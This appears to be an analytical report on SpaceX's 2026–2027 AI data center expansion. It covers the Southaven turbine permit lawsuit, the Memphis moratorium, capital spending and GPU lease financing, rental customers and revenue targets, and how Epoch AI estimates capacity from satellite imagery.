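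Buildings finished early may not suit later hardware, since Vera Rubin racks need more power and cooling than GB300 racks. SpaceX also intends to use the computer it is designing for its Starmind satellites in data centers on the ground, instead of conventional racks. Musk expects this to be simpler and cheaper, but a hall fitted out for today's racks might need changes to house the new design.

SpaceX's known projects fall well short of 20 GW, though, so overbuilding isn't its immediate problem. The TVA link, Starbase and Arizona add up to about 12 GW of new electricity. If a quarter of that is late, the remaining 9 GW could support about 7.5 GW of compute. To have the margin Musk described, SpaceX would need about 8 GW from further projects it has not made public, and would have to start most of them by mid-2027.

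## Permits, lawsuits and local rules

The first gas turbines at Southaven started up without an air permit, which Mississippi's environmental regulator thought they didn't need. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, says they needed one, and its federal lawsuit could in principle shut down part of the electricity supply for Colossus 2. Memphis has paused applications for new data centers.

### What a gas turbine needs before it may run

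Burning natural gas in a turbine produces nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, as well as carbon monoxide, fine particles and some formaldehyde. Under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, the owner of a large new source needs a permit before construction begins. To get one, the owner must generally show that the plant won't raise local air pollution above federal limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. A separate operating permit covers monitoring and reporting once the plant is running.

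A plant counts as large based on its potential to emit, the amount it would release in a year of running nonstop at full power. For simple gas turbines in areas that meet federal air standards, the threshold is generally 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the NAACP, puts the Southaven plant's potential at more than 1,700 tons. If that figure covers the 27 turbines in the lawsuit, each could emit about 63 tons a year on average, and four would cross the threshold.

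The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leaves most permits to state and local agencies. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) handles permits in Southaven. The Shelby County Health Department handles them in Memphis, and it permitted 15 turbines at Colossus 1 in July 2025. Each state also writes its air rules into an implementation plan, which federal courts can enforce once the EPA approves it.

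An agency can take up to a year to decide on a complete permit application for a large source, while SpaceX can put up a data center in about five months. Mobile turbines seemed to offer a way around the wait. Federal rules exempt some portable engines from these permits if they stay in one place for less than 12 months, which makes sense for a generator that a contractor tows from job to job. MDEQ similarly said the Southaven turbines were exempt because they were "mobile" and would be there for less than a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

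### The NAACP's case

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, on April 14, 2026. They allege the companies installed and ran 27 turbines in Southaven without a permit between August and December 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which summarizes reports by CNBC and TechCrunch. SemiAnalysis also counted 27 turbines there in February, so the number is probably right. Some coverage quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying "at least 35," but they were referring to "the Colossus site," which may mean Colossus 1 in Memphis.

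The plaintiffs argue that MDEQ has no authority to exempt a source that the Clean Air Act covers. They also deny that the turbines are mobile in any ordinary sense. They say each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

According to the lawsuit, the first turbines were installed on August 1, 2025. Any of those still in place a year later had exceeded the time limit for the exemption, even as MDEQ described it.

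In June, xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argued that the turbines were exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Act, and that such lawsuits by community groups are unconstitutional.

The NAACP is asking for civil penalties, pollution controls and an order to stop the violations. The maximum penalty is roughly $124,000 a day for each violation. A single continuous violation from August 1, 2025, to the end of October 2026 would carry a maximum of about $57 million, or about $1.5 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately for the whole period. Courts usually award much less, and even the maximum is small beside the roughly $37 billion cost of the 660,000 GB300s in Musk's 2026 schedule. An order to switch off turbines would do more damage to the pledge than a fine.

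On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would put such an order in place while the case continues. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* accused xAI of adding more unpermitted turbines instead of fixing the problem. SemiAnalysis counted 69 turbines in July, which confirms that the plant grew. The count doesn't show how many of the new turbines lacked permits, because some may belong to the permanent plant that Mississippi has permitted.

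### The government's attempt to end the case

The Clean Air Act allows private citizens to sue polluters when regulators don't act. On June 15 the Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that if the federal government chooses not to enforce the Act against a plant, nobody else can. It also cited national security, and xAI told an appeals court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the United States had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue for dismissal.

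On October 19, Judge Debra Brown allowed the head of the EPA to join the case but ruled that nothing in the Act lets the government end it over the plaintiffs' objection, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government had already appealed in September, treating her delay in ruling as a refusal. Brown called that appeal premature, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, declined to put the case on hold.

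On October 30, Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP has the right to sue, that citizen suits are constitutional, and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's implementation plan. The last holding is the most damaging for SpaceX because it removes the company's main reason for not having a permit.

The ruling leaves open whether xAI broke the law, what it should pay and whether any turbine must stop. SpaceX can still contest the facts, such as which turbines ran and when. As of early December, there is no sign of a later order, or of a ruling by Brown on the preliminary injunction the NAACP requested seven months earlier.

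A higher court could still side with the government. The environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* that three Supreme Court justices raised related questions in a 2023 case about lawsuits that private people bring on the government's behalf. Brown answered that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power." That distinguishes their suits from the 2023 case, though an appeals court may not find the difference decisive.

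If the ruling stands, a regulator's assurance will protect SpaceX less than it seemed to in 2025. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private groups can sometimes sue even after a state agency has approved a company's actions.

### Residents' concerns and what Memphis receives

The Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice. The group says that, besides nitrogen oxides, the turbines could release up to 180 tons of fine particles, 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year.

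Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a higher estimate of alleged emissions, at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. The formaldehyde figure is about 2.5 times Earthjustice's. The number of turbines grew by nearly the same factor between February and July, so the higher estimate probably covers the larger plant.

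None of these figures is a measurement of the air in Southaven. Actual emissions depend on how many hours the turbines run and what controls they have, and residents' exposure also depends on the wind. Monitors near the homes and the school would give a much better idea of the harm. The figures for potential emissions matter mainly in court, because the permit threshold is based on potential emissions.

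Memphis residents have also objected to the data centers' use of electricity and water. Johnathan Isom, who co-founded the community group Young Minds United, told the city council that Memphis needed time to study the risks before approving more data centers. He acknowledged the argument that the companies bring jobs and investment.

Tax revenue is the easiest benefit to check. Memphis has agreed to spend 25% of the tax revenue from Colossus on communities within five miles of it, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. For fiscal 2026, the city proposed dividing $3.3 million among nine projects, including $1.4 million for home repairs and other housing help and $500,000 to pay people to clean up the neighborhood. If the $3.3 million is the 25% share, Colossus brought in about $13 million in tax.

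The $3.3 million is useful to the neighborhoods, but it is less than the estimated price of one GB300 rack. It also comes from Memphis, and the people beside the Southaven turbines live in another city and state. SpaceX's efforts to limit the harm include the water recycling plant in Memphis and its agreement with MDEQ to remove the temporary turbines.

### The Memphis pause on new data centers

On October 20, the day of Musk's earnings call, the Memphis city council voted 7 to 5 to pause new data center applications for 135 days. A longer moratorium failed on a 6 to 6 tie. It would have lasted 18 months according to Gainor and Reiss (2026), in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*, but one year according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*. Two weeks earlier, a meeting on the subject had led to protests, calls to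 the police and a fist fight at City Hall.

The 135-day pause runs until March 5, 2027, so it seems to have taken effect on October 21, the day after the vote. Cardozo (2026) wrote in *Paul Young defiende pausa de 135 días para nuevas solicitudes* that it suspends new applications, but West Kentucky Star reported a halt to approvals, which could also affect projects that have already applied. Hardiman reported in *Council committee passes data center pause* that an August draft would have blocked building permits and site plans for new data centers.

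The pause does not affect Colossus 2, because the city has already approved its permits, Cardozo reported. Memphis also has no authority over the Gun Range site in Southaven. The pause would affect SpaceX only if it wanted to build on another site in Memphis.

Even then, the pause might not prevent a new building from opening in 2027. If SpaceX applied in March, the city approved the building within about five months, and construction took five months, as SemiAnalysis expected for MiniHard, the building could be ready by the end of the year. An 18-month moratorium would have ruled that out, since it would have lasted until April 2028.

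The city could still extend the pause. Mayor Paul Young has ordered a 90-day study of how to regulate large data centers, and he wants rules in place before Memphis considers new applications. But Councilwoman Rhonda Logan said the council can control only land use, and that Musk was able to build in Memphis because the land was already zoned for industry.

A developer might also challenge the pause in court. The council's attorney questioned whether the longer moratorium was legal, according to The Daily Memphian's *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall*. In Nashville, a federal judge dismissed a developer's lawsuit against a similar pause, but the developer plans to file an amended complaint.

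### If a court stopped the turbines

The 27 turbines in the lawsuit can produce about 18 MW each. A GB300 needs about 2.3 kW including cooling, so each turbine can run about 8,000 of them.

| Turbines stopped | Electricity lost | GB300s without power | Equivalent at the pledged pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 MW | 80,000 | 12 days of installations |
| 27 (the number in the lawsuit) | 495 MW | 217,000 | Just over a month |
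| 69 (all those counted in July) | 1,200 MW | 526,000 | More than two and a half months |

These are upper estimates because they assume that every turbine was running at full power and that SpaceX had no replacement power. The scenario in the last row is also unlikely, since a court would have little reason to stop turbines that have valid permits.

Losing 10 turbines would be manageable. It would cut a 1.2 GW supply by 15%, and SpaceX could lower the power limit on every accelerator instead of switching some off. Computing output would probably fall by less than 15%, because the last few watts supplied to each chip add the least performance.

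Losing 27 turbines would be harder to make up for. Full batteries could replace them for about 12 hours. The new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority could replace them permanently, but under Epoch AI's projection, Colossus 2 would already be short by 637 MW in early 2027. Without the 27 turbines, the shortfall would be about 1.1 GW, so even a full gigawatt from the connection would leave the site short by roughly 130 MW, enough power for almost 60,000 GB300s.

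SpaceX could also start more of its permitted turbines, or ask the judge for time to obtain permits and fit pollution controls to the others. Judges often allow a transition period when an immediate shutdown would cause serious disruption, and the government's national security argument might help SpaceX get one. The temporary turbines must be gone by July 2027 anyway, so an injunction early that year might only remove them a few months sooner.

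A shutdown would not appear in SpaceX's quarterly figures because the company reports nameplate compute, which would stay the same even if 217,000 accelerators lost electricity.

For the 2027 target, the permits SpaceX still needs elsewhere matter more than the lawsuit. The 27 turbines supply about 0.5 GW, while the Texas fuel cells and the Arizona campus, which still await approval, together involve about 10 GW. If SpaceX applies for a permit for another large gas plant in 2027 and the agency takes the full year to decide, the plant will come too late to help meet the target.

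## What it costs and who pays

SpaceX expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on buildings and equipment in the last three months of 2026, about twice what it spent in each of the previous two quarters. Adding the 10 GW that Musk forecast for 2027 would cost at least $225 billion more. SpaceX has far less cash than that, so the plan depends on lenders and on the AI companies that rent its accelerators.

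### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on assets that last for years, such as data centers, turbines and accelerators.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capital expenditure | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $18.4 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Third | $19.6 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Fourth (forecast) | $35 billion to $40 billion | |

The third-quarter spending and the forecast come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). About $16 billion of the second-quarter total went to AI, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist. SpaceX spent billions of dollars more that quarter than analysts had expected, and its shares fell more than 8% in late trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026).

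In August, SpaceX told investors to expect spending "very similar" to the second quarter's, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Second-quarter spending was about half of what SpaceX now forecasts for the fourth quarter.

The new spending forecast of $35 billion to $40 billion is some of the best evidence that SpaceX is acting on the pledge. Three months of GB300s at the pledged pace would cost about $33 billion at the reported rack price. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because part of the forecast spending will go to rockets and satellites, and some may be for accelerators that arrive in 2027.

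### The cost of a gigawatt

Cape Fear Advisors calculated a lower and an upper bound on the cost per gigawatt from SpaceX's own figures. For the lower bound, it took the bottom of the fourth-quarter forecast, $35 billion, and assumed that the AI business would get about 84% of it, the same share as in the third quarter. Dividing the resulting $29 billion by 1.3 GW, the most SpaceX would add if it reached 3 GW by New Year, gives $22.5 billion per gigawatt.

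The estimate's upper bound is about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, which is the AI business's total capital expenditure up to the end of September ($58.8 billion) divided by the 1.7 GW installed by then.

In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used a round estimate of $50 billion for a complete new gigawatt, more than twice the lower bound. The lower bound is smaller partly because it leaves out what SpaceX paid in earlier quarters for some of the land, buildings and turbines behind its fourth-quarter capacity. It also leaves out anything SpaceX has leased, or has received but not yet paid for.

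The lower bound of $22.5 billion per gigawatt is almost certainly too low. At $4 million and 137 kW each, GB300 racks cost $29 billion per gigawatt, before buildings, power or cooling. SpaceX may get a better price, but probably not one low enough to fit those other costs within $22.5 billion.

The upper bound could be too high because it includes money spent on unfinished capacity, or too low because it excludes leased equipment. SpaceX acquired $3.9 billion of equipment through leases in the first half of 2026, and adding only that raises the figure to $37 billion. Cape Fear Advisors also found an all-in cost of about $37 billion per gigawatt at a site of Nscale, which rents out AI computing. The most plausible figure for SpaceX is therefore $35 billion to $40 billion.

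The table applies all three published figures to one month of the pledge and to the 2027 target, at 1.9 kW per GB300 and 3.15 kW per Vera Rubin.

| Cost per gigawatt | 200,000 GB300s | 200,000 Vera Rubins | 10 GW in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22.5 billion | $8.6 billion | $14.2 billion | $225 billion |
| $34.5 billion | $13.1 billion | $21.7 billion | $345 billion |
| $50 billion | $19.0 billion | $31.5 billion | $500 billion |

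Cape Fear Advisors gives a higher maximum of $362 billion for 2027 because it allows for 10.5 GW, which SpaceX would need if it started the year with only 2.5 GW.

Even the cheapest month in the table costs more than SpaceX's monthly revenue, which averaged $4.9 billion in the third quarter. At the lowest estimate for 2027, SpaceX would spend about $56 billion a quarter. Amazon spent $53.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the most of the large technology companies that Tunguz compared.

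### Cash, debt and the gap

SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, according to its quarterly report to regulators, *Form 10-Q* (2026). It also had $38.6 billion in securities it could sell quickly and $5 billion available under a credit line. Its debt was $38.0 billion.

SpaceX has $89.9 billion in cash and securities, slightly more than it raised in its stock market listing. Fourth-quarter capital expenditure would reduce that to $50–55 billion, not counting new borrowing or cash from operations. At the lowest estimate of capital expenditure for 2027, the remainder would last about three months.

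SpaceX's existing businesses can pay for only a small part of the expansion. In the second quarter, they produced about $2.2 billion in operating cash flow (cash before investment), which covered 12% of capital expenditure. Tunguz put the same ratio at 155% for Microsoft, 87% for Alphabet and 39% for CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI computing. Peers reports in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX used up $16 billion of cash that quarter, twice its revenue.

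SpaceX did better in the third quarter, making a net profit of $4.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Posts $4.4 Billion Profit as Capital Spending Exceeds Revenue* (2026). But capital expenditure still exceeded revenue by $5 billion, so that quarter's sales could not have covered it.

SpaceX's capital expenditure of $19.6 billion in the third quarter leaves out some of what it owes for the buildout. Its unpaid bills to suppliers rose by $5.0 billion in the quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If that increase was all for equipment and construction, SpaceX took delivery of nearly $25 billion worth.

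SpaceX has also sold AI equipment and rented it back in three deals linked to the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Accounting rules treat these deals as loans rather than sales because SpaceX kept too much control of the equipment. EconoTimes reports about $12.9 billion of debt and finance leases connected with the deals.

SpaceX wrote in the quarterly filing that it expects to have enough money for at least the next 12 months. It is counting on "other financing activities" as well as its existing cash, so it assumes that lenders or investors will provide more.

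### The $51.3 billion lease

The largest new source of money is a lease SpaceX signed on December 1. A company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo Global Management will buy up to $51.3 billion of accelerators and related equipment and rent them to SpaceX.

Under the terms reported in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch before Apollo's company buys it, or about $7.7 billion in all. SpaceX repays the other $43.6 billion in 19 quarterly installments, with interest of about 8.28% a year. At the end it can buy the equipment for a nominal sum.

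With every batch running, the payments would start at about $3.2 billion a quarter and fall as SpaceX paid down the balance. Interest over the term would total about $9 billion, so SpaceX would pay roughly $60 billion for $51.3 billion of equipment.

News reports give several sizes for what appears to be one deal. SpaceX announced a commitment of about $40 billion on October 26, and Morales (2026) described it a month later in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) compares the December lease with an earlier $44 billion financing as if they were separate. But the $43.6 billion that SpaceX will repay in installments is 85% of $51.3 billion, so adding the figures would count the same money twice.

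According to *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026), the leased accelerators are Vera Rubins, and SpaceX expected the leases to begin in the first half of 2027. At $4 million to $6 million a rack, $51.3 billion would buy 616,000 to 923,000 of these accelerators, enough for three to five months of installations at the pledged pace.

The terms became tougher for SpaceX between October and December. The October version had no upfront payment, spread repayment over 20 quarters and left the interest rate open. Days before SpaceX announced it, talks on the rate had reopened because of swings in the credit markets, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg report. The lenders wanted more protection but also agreed to finance more equipment.

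Morales describes the lease as "hell-or-high-water," so SpaceX must keep paying whatever happens to the equipment or to its own business. If SpaceX defaults, the lenders can take back the accelerators and sell them. Some lenders worried that SpaceX might have launched the accelerators into orbit by then, because the contract might not require it to keep them on Earth. The accelerators could also lose value quickly, because Nvidia plans two newer products by 2028, well before the leases end.

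The lease will also make SpaceX's spending harder to follow, because when another company buys the equipment, most of the cost usually stays out of the tenant's capital expenditure. SpaceX could therefore report lower capital expenditure in 2027 than the table above suggests and still install accelerators on schedule. Second Order by TKN expects the annual report to show how SpaceX accounts for the lease.

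The lease covers only part of the 2027 bill. SpaceX would have about $52 billion of its own after the fourth quarter, and Apollo's company would finance $43.6 billion. If the bill came to $225 billion, the lowest estimate, SpaceX would still need roughly $130 billion from operations, new debt or new shares. That is more than three times its September debt and one and a half times what it raised in its listing. At $50 billion per gigawatt, it would need about $400 billion.

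Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Nvidia to finance some of its own sales, and thought this was probably why Musk had committed SpaceX to Nvidia alone. Nvidia already owns shares in SpaceX, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A merger with Tesla might give SpaceX access to more cash. Musk supported the idea in October, but EconoTimes reported that the companies had not agreed on any terms.

### Who rents the accelerators

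Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to about 325,000 accelerators. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000, under a contract that runs from October 2026 to June 2029. Reflection AI, a startup that develops open AI models, pays about $150 million a month. Together the three contracts are worth about $28 billion a year.

Google's rent works out at $11.46 an hour for each accelerator, more than twice Anthropic's $5.27. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's share includes many of the older H100s and H200s at Colossus 1.

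Google may soon rent more computing power from SpaceX, since Musk said in late November that it wanted additional capacity (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*). SemiAnalysis predicted in August that Microsoft would become SpaceX's largest customer and considered a 3 GW contract realistic, but there is no evidence that Microsoft has signed one.

Either SpaceX or its cloud customers can end their contracts on 90 days' notice, but SpaceX cannot cancel its own capital commitments, according to The Primer Desk, a website that analyzes company filings. If Anthropic and Google both gave notice, they would owe about $6.5 billion in rent for the notice period.

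SpaceX reported $14.1 billion in new cloud agreements in its second-quarter results, according to Fortune (2026), but Google alone would pay about $30 billion if it stayed until June 2029. The reported total may be lower because SpaceX left out most of the rent that customers could avoid by canceling.

The right to cancel also helps SpaceX, which can end a contract if rents rise or if it needs the accelerators for Grok.

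One customer, almost certainly Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Google's contract had not started, and to be that customer, the US government would have had to supply more than 70% of SpaceX's non-AI revenue.

Anthropic's published rent is only $3.75 billion a quarter, so the company probably paid about $1.3 billion for something else. At the same price per accelerator, $1.3 billion would rent about 110,000 more, which is the size of one of SpaceX's blocks, though the match may be a coincidence.

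SpaceX's AI business, which it now calls Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Second Order by TKN. If the largest customer's $5.0 billion was all for computing, that customer supplied two-thirds of the business's revenue. Google's contract should have reduced the dependence on that customer from October.

### What SpaceX keeps for Grok

SpaceX had about 780,000 accelerators in late September. The 435,000 promised to Anthropic and Google leave at most 345,000, or 44%, for Grok, the coding tool Cursor and smaller customers.

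That share will rise quickly unless SpaceX signs more contracts. If it installs another 660,000 accelerators by New Year, as Musk planned in September, it will have about 1 million more than it has promised to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX would then need new customers for most of that million, or a very large amount of its own work to run on them.

Musk's main plan for Grok is the cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubins that he wants to finish by the end of June 2027. It would train models about 2.3 times as fast as the 440,000 GB300s Colossus 2 had in September, based on Nvidia's ratings for 4-bit calculations.

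The racks for this cluster would cost $4 million to $6 million each, or $24 billion to $37 billion in total. The Apollo lease is large enough to pay for all of them, starts at about the right time and covers the right hardware. Miller also reported that the leased accelerators would power Grok, so the lease may well be how SpaceX plans to pay for the cluster.

SpaceX would earn no rent from the 440,000 Vera Rubin accelerators it used to train Grok. At the price Google pays per accelerator, renting them out would bring in about $44 billion a year, and probably more, because a Vera Rubin is faster than anything Google could have rented in October. SpaceX would be giving up that income in the hope that a better Grok eventually earns more. Until then, the cluster would depend on money from customers such as Anthropic and Google, whose own models compete with Grok.

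### The revenue target

Musk told investors in October that SpaceX's annualized revenue would be "somewhere between $500 billion and $1 trillion" by the end of 2027. In August he had expected yearly revenue to reach $1 trillion in 2030. Annualized revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so a fast-growing company reaches a given figure sooner on that measure than in yearly revenue.

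SpaceX's annualized third-quarter revenue was about $58 billion. It would have to grow more than eightfold in five quarters to reach the bottom of Musk's range.

Revenue per watt, or annualized revenue divided by computing capacity, is a useful test. Cape Fear Advisors puts SpaceX's current level at about $15 and estimates that the target requires $25 to $76. The $25 figure is based on $500 billion of revenue from 20 GW, which Musk called only a small possibility. With 13 GW, SpaceX would need $38 to $77 per watt, or two and a half to five times today's level.

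| Revenue per watt | Basis | Annualized revenue from 13 GW |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | SpaceX's current level, as estimated by Cape Fear Advisors | $195 billion |
| $18 | All third-quarter AI revenue, including advertising and Cursor | $231 billion |
| $38 | Needed for the bottom of Musk's range | $500 billion |
| $53 | Google's rent, if its accelerators are GB300s | $686 billion |
| $77 | Needed for the top of Musk's range | $1 trillion |

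At least one customer, Google, will pay more than $38 per watt in rent. To reach $500 billion, SpaceX would have to rent out about 9 of its 13 GW at Google's price, assuming its rockets, satellites and other businesses kept earning about $28 billion a year. Even renting out all 13 GW at that price would not get it to $1 trillion.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who are among the most optimistic analysts of SpaceX, forecast $300 billion by the end of 2027. They assume SpaceX will rent out half the computing it adds that year and use the rest for Grok and Cursor. Their forecast is $200 billion below the bottom of Musk's range, but they made it in August, before he raised his compute target.

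In August, chief financial officer Bret Johnsen said $100 billion of annualized revenue was within reach for December 2026, according to Fortune. Adding Google's contract raises the third-quarter annualized revenue from $58 billion to about $69 billion. SpaceX could earn the remaining $31 billion by renting out about 310,000 more accelerators at Google's price. It would have enough hardware if it kept to the pledged pace from October, but it would also have to find customers within weeks.

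### Whether the rent can repay the investment

The case for spending this much is that AI companies want large amounts of computing immediately and few suppliers can provide it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say SpaceX can deliver a large cluster three to five months after a customer orders it and can charge $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. They estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of GB300s by selling access to their models, so even the top price would leave them a large margin.

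They conclude that SpaceX would recover its investment in less than a year. Their own numbers don't quite support this, because a gigawatt that costs $50 billion to build and rents for $50 billion a year takes a full year to pay back, even if electricity and staff cost nothing. The claim is more plausible if construction costs less. The table shows how many months of rent would recover the investment, before running costs.

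| Annual rent per gigawatt | Cost of $22.5 billion | Cost of $34.5 billion | Cost of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| $30 billion | 9 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| $12 billion | 23 months | 35 months | 50 months |

The last row uses a price of $3 per accelerator-hour, which SemiAnalysis calls conservative for GB300s rented from specialist cloud companies. Google pays SpaceX almost four times as much. Microsoft takes in about $14 billion a year per gigawatt of computing it provides to OpenAI, close to the figure in the last row.

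Customers seem to pay SpaceX's high prices to get capacity sooner, and that premium could shrink just as most of SpaceX's new capacity arrives. Microsoft had signed contracts for over 10 GW by August, and SemiAnalysis expects that capacity to open in late 2027 and 2028. Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators will also do about twice as much inference per watt as GB300s, which should lower rents for older accelerators. Customers with 90-day exit clauses could use either development to demand a lower price.

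Lower rental prices alone would probably not leave SpaceX unable to pay for the leased accelerators. If Vera Rubin racks cost $6 million each, the Apollo lease would provide about 1.9 GW. Renting out all of it at $12 billion per gigawatt would bring in $23 billion a year, against first-year lease payments of about $13 billion. The remaining $10 billion would have to cover electricity, buildings and staff.

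SpaceX would have a bigger problem if it lacked electricity or customers for the accelerators. It expects each lease to begin when the accelerators arrive, and the lease does not cover the buildings or power plants they need. If the full order sat idle, SpaceX would still owe about $3.2 billion a quarter. Losing its largest customer would cost it a further $5 billion a quarter until it found a replacement.

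## What has been installed, and how earlier dates turned out

SpaceX has not yet shown that it can bring 200,000 accelerators online in a month. In the third quarter of 2026 its nameplate compute grew by the equivalent of about 53,000 GB300s a month. The fastest growth Epoch AI has recorded at Colossus 2 was about 95,000 a month, in the spring. Neither figure covers the weeks since October 20. For those weeks outsiders have to rely on SpaceX's filings, satellite images and Musk's posts, all of which can be misleading.

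### SpaceX's quarterly figures

SpaceX's nameplate figures are the strongest evidence, but they are published late. On October 16, Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, put the company's compute at 1.4 GW, the latest published figure. That figure was for the end of June, and SpaceX had reached 1.7 GW by the end of September. In early December, the newest figure is more than two months old, and the next will probably appear in late January or February.

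Nameplate compute includes accelerators without power, so a building that SpaceX filled on December 31 and connected to power in February would count toward 2026. Rounding matters less, but a tenth of a gigawatt is still about 53,000 GB300s, or eight days of installations at the pledged pace.

The listing documents, as Epoch AI quotes them, described Colossus 2 cluster by cluster. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power," and the second had 110,000 GB300s and 220 MW. The next phase was to add at least 220,000 GB300s and more than 400 MW. These figures work out to 1.8 to 2.0 kW per accelerator, which agrees with the rack specifications.

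### How Epoch AI estimates capacity from images

Public lists of data centers vary in accuracy, and satellite images provide an independent check on them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The images are especially useful for AI sites because most of the cooling equipment is outdoors or on the roof.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers turn such pictures into an estimate of power:

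1. They identify the type of cooling equipment, then count the units and the fans on each one.
2. They estimate how much heat one unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. They multiply that by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is IT power.
4. Where they know how many accelerators a site has, they make a second estimate by multiplying that number by the server power per accelerator, then by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment.
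5. For facility power, they multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and usually by 1.4 for others.

Epoch AI trusts the accelerator-based estimate more than the cooling-based one, but it used both for Colossus 2. An image from September 8, 2025, showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW. The gas turbines in Mississippi were not fully connected then, but appeared to be by October 19. Epoch AI concluded that this was the 210 MW cluster in the listing documents, multiplied 210 by 1.14 and published 239 MW.

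Its figures for Colossus 2 are therefore less independent of SpaceX than they look. The site's 946 MW in mid-June came from SpaceX's own numbers, which added up to about 830 MW of server power. The cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power and the generating equipment about 900 MW. The images confirmed that SpaceX could cool and power roughly what it had described, but they could not show how many accelerators were inside.

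The method also has a wide margin of error. A cooling unit's true capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but the cooling estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values Epoch AI could find. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 1,246 MW, that range is 890 to 1,740 MW. The 850 MW difference is about the power needed for two months of GB300 installations at the pledged pace.

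Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Colossus 2 also uses air-cooled condensers, but Epoch AI has since learned to recognize them.

The bigger difficulty in tracking the pledge is that estimates lag behind installation. High-resolution images are sporadic, and Epoch AI's August page for Colossus 2 had only five, the latest from June 23. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed the site at 946 MW, below an Amazon data center in Indiana. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 1,246 MW and ranked Colossus 2 first. The extra 300 MW came from work done over the summer and autumn that Epoch AI hadn't yet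 counted, not from three weeks of installation.

A finished building may also stand idle. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, looked for signs that a Chinese site was running. They found water vapor above a cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around fan blades, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes its picture. Colossus 2 uses dry cooling, so it gives off no such vapor, but moving fans or thermal images from a drone could still show that a building is in use.

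### Musk's posts

Musk usually posts names, accelerator counts and dates weeks or months before anyone else, and nearly everything known about the newest buildings at Colossus 2 comes from him. But most of these posts are forecasts, and even his statements about the present can describe a site as he expects it to be later, as his January 2026 claim of 1 GW did.

Other publications repeat Musk's numbers, which can make one post look like several sources. Cleanview, which tracks data centers, credited Colossus 2 with roughly 550,000 accelerators in a profile that uses a satellite image from May 2026. Musk had announced that number the year before. Epoch AI's build log lists 220,000 there in early April and 440,000 in mid-June.

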